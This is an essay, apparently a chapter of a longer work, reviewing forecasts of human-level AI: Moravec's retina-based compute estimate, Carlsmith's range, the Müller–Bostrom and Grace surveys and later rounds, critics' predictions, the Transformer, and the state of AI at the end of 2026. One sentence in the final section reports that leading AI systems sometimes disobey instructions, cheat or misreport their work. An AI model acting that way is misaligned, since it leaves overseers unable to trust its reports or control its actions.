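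Later work on learning-to-learn favours the first two replies. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict text, could do many simple tasks after being given a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Some of the evidence on composition came from Lake, who in 2018 worked with Marco Baroni to train networks to carry out invented commands such as "walk twice". The networks then learned "jump" on its own but almost always failed at "jump twice". In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported that an ordinary Transformer could match people on a similar test after training on many small artificial languages. The network needed no built-in rules for combining words, but its designers had to choose training tasks that rewarded combining them.

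These results weaken the claim that designers must build in the ingredients by hand. They do less to counter Lake and colleagues' point about how much experience learning takes. By Moore's estimates, a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech, which at 120 words a minute is 72 million words. Kocijan and colleagues mention language models trained on half a trillion words, roughly 7,000 times as many.

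## Forecasts of human-level machines and how they have fared

Lake and colleagues listed abilities that machines lacked in 2016 but did not predict when machines would acquire them. Other researchers predicted when machines would reach human level, either by comparing computers with the brain or by polling their colleagues. Many more gave opinions without dates, which are harder to check.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

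Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from a piece of nerve tissue whose job programmers could already do. The retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement before it sends signals on to the brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put its output at about a million such detections, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

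1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gave him 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. In another version, which the Foresight Institute quotes, he scaled by weight. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina's 0.02 grams, and he rounded the resulting 75 million MIPS up to 100 million.

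The two versions agree because nerve tissue has about the same density everywhere, so neither confirms the other. Counting neurons gives a different answer. Moravec puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, only 1,000 times as many, which would make the brain equivalent to 1 million MIPS. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls an earlier estimate of 10 million MIPS, also based on neuron count.

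He checked his figure against Deep Blue, whose chess calculations he rated at about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply 1/30 of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if it were 1/3,000, the same reasoning would make the brain 100 times as powerful as he estimated.

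In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) gave more weight to a method based on counting the signals between neurons. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ of these signals cross the brain's synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate the effect of each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ would be needed. He warned that the science was far from settled.

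Moravec's figure falls inside this range, but the range covers a factor of 10,000. If computing power doubles every two years, it takes more than 26 years to grow by that factor, so even a perfect forecast of chip prices would leave the date uncertain by that much.

### When the hardware arrived

Moravec expected computers with 100 million MIPS to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. By his account, AI programs in 1998 ran on about 500 MIPS, so reaching 100 million required a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, the pace he saw in the late 1990s, this would take until 2016. Doubling every 18 months would take until 2024, and doubling every two years until 2033.

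Moravec's 1998 forecast was close for one made over two decades ahead. Carlsmith noted that in 2020 Nvidia's V100, a chip costing roughly $10,000, could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. In 2022 Nvidia sold a graphics card for video games, the RTX 4090, with a theoretical peak of about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for $1,600. The comparison is inexact because a FLOP is not quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions, and real programs run below the peak.

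The largest computers reached the figure much sooner. IBM's BlueGene/L passed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2005, and IBM's Roadrunner passed 10¹⁵ in 2008. Neither showed any general ability. Speed was not sufficient, because nobody knew which program to run. BlueGene/L doesn't show what the best possible program could have done with that speed, however, because the owners of such machines largely used them for physics and not for AI, as Moravec had predicted.

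Finding the program takes computing power too. Carlsmith gives the example of a version of ResNet that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. A rough equivalent for a person is the brain's speed multiplied by a 30-year upbringing, which is about a billion seconds:

10¹⁴ × 10⁹ = 10²³ FLOP

By this measure, AlexNet, at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, had about 200,000 times too little training compute. OpenAI's GPT-3 passed the threshold in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP but was still far from able to do most human jobs. This does not refute the comparison, because Carlsmith's range would put the threshold anywhere between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, but a range that wide is of little use for forecasting dates.

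Moravec's argument about AI research has held up better than his calculation. He pointed out that AI programs ran on computers of about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, and he blamed this lack of computing power for much of the field's slow progress. He expected learning to replace hand-written rules as machines got faster. He also expected large computers "at the factory" to process big training sets and pass the results to smaller machines, which is roughly how AI companies now operate.

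The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a bolder forecast from similar calculations. According to Dettmers (2015), Kurzweil predicted brain-like computing power for 2020 and the first machines of at least human intelligence for 2030. Dettmers himself estimated the brain's computing power at around 10²¹ FLOP/s, ten million times Moravec's figure, and thought such machines were still far off.

### The polls of 2012 and 2013

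Surveys collect the judgement of people who know the software as well as the hardware. In 2006, at a conference marking fifty years of AI research, 123 people answered a survey on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty chose "more than 50 years" and another fifty chose "never".

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, and asked by what year there would be a 50% chance that it existed.

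| Group | Replies | Median year for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 |
| 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

The overall median is the same as that of the AGI group, who had chosen to work on general intelligence and supplied 42% of the replies. Every other group gave a later year. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, criticized the sample for this and added that only the 29 most-cited authors counted as leading experts. Still, those 29 gave 2050, so a better sample would have moved the result by only about a decade.

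The overall median year for a 90% chance of human-level machines was 2075. But Müller and Bostrom left out the 28 people who answered "never" to that question, so the true median was later.

They also asked which approaches might contribute most to such a machine, allowing more than one answer. Cognitive science came top with 47.9%. Only 39.6% chose neural networks, 37.3% faster hardware and 35.5% large datasets, the three things AlexNet had combined when it won its contest in the months when these polls began.

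### The 2016 survey and its two answers

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people (21%) replied. Their definition of human-level machines was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's because it required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years, or by 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years.

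Other respondents instead estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answer was 122 years. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task better can do every occupation better. The date for occupations therefore can't sensibly be later than the date for tasks, and the 77-year difference between them comes from the wording of the questions.

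A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. Some people named the year in which the chance would reach 50%, while others gave the chance for fixed years, such as 25 years ahead. In a regression on the logarithm of the forecast, naming a year had a coefficient of −0.34, so it made forecasts about 29% shorter (e^(−0.34) ≈ 0.71). Grace and colleagues could not tell which version was more accurate, so they averaged the two.

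Where respondents had studied made an even larger difference. Those with first degrees from Asia forecast 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America forecast 74. The survey detected no difference by seniority or number of citations, which is reassuring because non-respondents had on average 65% more citations than respondents.

Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI institute in Seattle, thought such surveys overstated experts' confidence that human-level machines were coming. In 2016 he asked fellows of the main American AI society when superintelligence would arrive, and 92.5% of the 80 who replied said it would take more than 25 years or never happen. This is consistent with a median forecast of 45 years for human-level machines, which are an easier goal.

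### Scoring the milestones

Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower achievements, and the forecast dates for many of them have now passed. The table lists some whose outcome is fairly clear, with the year in which respondents thought each would become 50% likely.

| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | Missed, as people were still ahead that year |
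| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Missed, as robots were far slower |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2024 | About on time, judging by Whisper |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could in 2021 |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2024 | Missed |
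| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Agent57 passed the human scores in 2020 |
| Write a good school history essay | 2026 | Language models could by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeek reported a score above the best human one in 2025 |

Of the eight milestones due by 2026, five arrived roughly on time or early and three did not. Forecasters had given each a 50% chance of arriving by its date, so four would be expected, and as a group they were not badly wrong about the pace. This is a loose check, because the eight are not a random sample and progress on one tends to bring progress on others.

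Survey respondents did worse at predicting the order in which machines would acquire skills. They expected machines to fold laundry nearly thirty years before winning university mathematics competitions. In 1998, Moravec had described human skills as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination among the highest peaks. His description predicted the order much better than the survey did, though he also placed social interaction on the peaks, and machines that converse fluently arrived before machines that fold shirts.

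The most distant forecasts are still unresolved. Respondents expected a machine to write a bestselling book by 2049 and to do publishable mathematical research routinely, choosing its own theorems, by 2059.

### How the dates moved

The combined forecast of when machines would be better than people at every task hardly changed for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which describes a 2019 survey, put the date at 2060, and the 2022 round of the series that Grace and colleagues had started gave almost the same year. After ChatGPT came out, the 2023 round gave 2047, thirteen years earlier than the round a year before, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the fourth round, from December 2024, gave 2042.

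Many people therefore changed their minds after one kind of program succeeded. They were right to respond to the evidence, but the 2016 answers contained little information about when the change would come. The fourth round also had a response rate of only 10%, and its organisers think it includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies. Respondents' forecasts are still inconsistent, as they put the automation of every occupation at 2098, 56 years after they expect machines to do every task better.

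In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about AGI. Its definition covers only non-physical work and requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events.

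The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. They put the chance of that at 80%, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The conditional chance is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which suggests a date of about 2057. That is fifteen years later than in the researchers' survey, even though the experts' definition of AGI leaves out plumbing and surgery. The two groups answered different questions, but both are experts by any ordinary standard.

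### Plateaus and ladders

Other experts gave reasons instead of dates, and a reason can be sound even when the prediction based on it is wrong. In 2012 Ernest Davis, later an organiser of the Winograd Schema Challenge, wrote that software for vision and language tended to "plateau out at a level considerably below human abilities". In his account, quoted by Grace, a trivial rule does fairly well. For example, linking each pronoun to the nearest suitable noun is right 75% to 80% of the time. Moderate effort improves on the rule, and enormous amounts of data and statistics add a little more, but then progress almost stops. A program from 1979 extracted about 40% of the facts from newspaper stories on subjects such as earthquakes, and systems 35 years later extracted between 60% and 70%, though on different tests.

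Davis fairly described the methods he knew, and he mentioned Hinton's recent success as a startling exception. But his forecast failed quickly. The winning error on ImageNet fell by more than three-quarters in the next three years, and language models nearly solved his own Winograd schemas by 2019. Davis had attributed the plateaus to the tasks, but they were limits of particular families of methods.

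Roger Moore made the same mistake in 2012, when he thought transcription of conversation was approaching a floor of 20% to 50% errors. That same year, a deep network had an error rate of 16.1% on Switchboard calls, and in 2016 Microsoft reported 5.8%. Error rates fell below his floor largely because of a new method, of the kind he had called for in 2003.

In November 2012, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that deep learning was useful but had no obvious way to represent causes, handle abstract ideas or draw logical inferences. He compared it to a better ladder, which does not necessarily get anyone to the moon. He gave no date for human-level machines, so he made no forecast that could fail. He described the limits of 2012 networks accurately. His suggestion that the missing abilities would have to come from other techniques looks much weaker now that trained networks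 write working programs and mathematical proofs, although many use outside tools such as code interpreters and proof checkers.

In the same year, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI since the 1960s, used a similar image to warn of the "first-step fallacy". The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had used the term in the 1960s for the assumption that any improvement in a program is a step along a continuous path to human intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart had compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The warning is sound and applies to every record in digit reading or photograph labelling, but it doesn't show which steps are false ones. It would have applied equally to convolution and backpropagation, which led to much further progress, and to the hand-built knowledge bases of the 1980s, which mostly did not.

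At a meeting at MIT in 2011, Noam Chomsky said that programs which predict data statistically without explaining it are not a scientific success. Peter Norvig of Google replied in an essay that nearly all working systems for speech, translation and search were statistical, and that accurate prediction was evidence that a system had captured something real. He also quoted Chomsky's 1969 remark that the probability of a sentence was an "entirely useless" notion. That remark was badly wrong about engineering, since today's language models begin by learning to predict such probabilities. Chomsky's complaint about explanation still has some force, because a model that needs thousands of times as many words as a child to learn a language does not explain how the child learns it.

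### Optimists and official reports

The best-known optimistic statement of the period is a 2015 *Nature* review by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They expected deep learning to have many more successes soon, because it needs little manual design and so benefits from increases in computing power and data. They thought learning without labels would become far more important. They also expected recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, to handle language much better once they learned to attend selectively to parts of the text.

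These predictions were all correct except the one about recurrent networks, which a different design replaced within a few years. But the three researchers did not say when machines would reach human level, or that these methods alone would get them there. They expected major progress to come from combining learned representations with complex reasoning.

Two official reports in 2016 were more cautious. Stanford's *One Hundred Year Study* forecast specialised uses in homes, hospitals and transport by 2030, and said machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. It also said self-driving transport would soon be commonplace, which was too early for most places. The White House report accepted what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. "Decades" means 2036 at the earliest, so the forecast has not yet failed,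 though far fewer private-sector experts would now agree with it.

### What researchers added after 2016

An optimist who expected in 2012 that nearly human-level machines would arrive in the late 2020s may turn out to be right. How much credit the forecast deserves depends on how the machines were developed, and they were not simply improved image recognisers.

The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, replaced step-by-step reading with a calculation called attention. For every word the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The weight that word i gives to word j is

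weight = e^(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) ÷ sum of e^(qᵢ·kₘ/√d) over all words m

where qᵢ·kⱼ multiplies the query of one word by the key of the other and adds up the products, and d is the length of the lists. The word's new representation is the average of all the values, weighted in this way. If "it" scores 2 against "trophy" and 0 against "suitcase", and only those two words matter, the weights are 88% and 12%. In training, the network can do this for every word in a passage at the same time, which suits a GPU.

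Text pretraining then gave such networks a task with practically unlimited examples. The network predicts each next word and receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. The penalty is 4.6 for a probability of 1% and 0.7 for a probability of 50%. In 2001, Banko and Brill had also taken labels from the text itself, without human annotation, for ten pairs of words. Predicting every word draws on grammar, facts, arithmetic and anything else people write about, so one network picks up many skills, whereas DeepMind had to train a new network for each Atari game.

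Developers then trained pretrained language models further with reinforcement learning. The network attempts a problem, a person or a program judges the result, for instance by running the code, and training makes successful attempts more likely. AlphaGo had improved by playing in a similar way, but starting from a pretrained language model lets the method work on tasks that someone can describe in words. Developers also let models reason at length before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an early sign of what this could do: language models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step, although the models had not become any larger.

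Moravec's calculation includes none of this, and the surveys include hardly any of it. Someone who said in 2012 that labelled photographs and faster chips would lead to general machines was wrong about the route, whether or not the predicted date proves right. The broader claim, that methods which learn from data and can use more computing power would keep beating hand-built ones, deserves credit because every addition was a method of that kind.

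### The position at the end of 2026

Anthropic, a leading AI company, reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, compared with seconds in 2023. They sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misreport their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. In September ARC Prize, a foundation that tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on its standard set-up for ARC-AGI-3 and did not claim that the model was AGI.

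AI has advanced fastest in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that experts in 2025 estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions with a million-dollar reward, by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported second-hand, in *AI #196* of his newsletter thezvi, that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved one of these problems, the Riemann Hypothesis, in a form that a computer can check. If the proof stands, it came about fourteen years before 2040. The same issue describes AI systems as still remarkably bad at writing.

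Recent short-range forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He also scored his own forecasts as too slow.

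Accurate short-range forecasts do not settle the dispute over when human-level machines will arrive. When Epoch AI scored predictions for 2025, people who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. The two groups can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what follows from them. Ege Erdil, who has publicly argued that AGI is decades away, and Eli Lifland, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, disagree in this way.

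Lifland has since moved his forecast earlier. In autumn 2026 METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed things down. They define this as a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi), put the chance of its arriving in 2027 at a little under 50%. Such a system would still be a specialist by the standard of the 2016 survey, which asked about machines that could do every task people do.

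The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Of these, 52.4% said that reaching AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 22.3% said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside the system's training. With a sample this small, the percentages could easily be off by eight or ten points, but researchers still appear to disagree about whether AGI has already been achieved.
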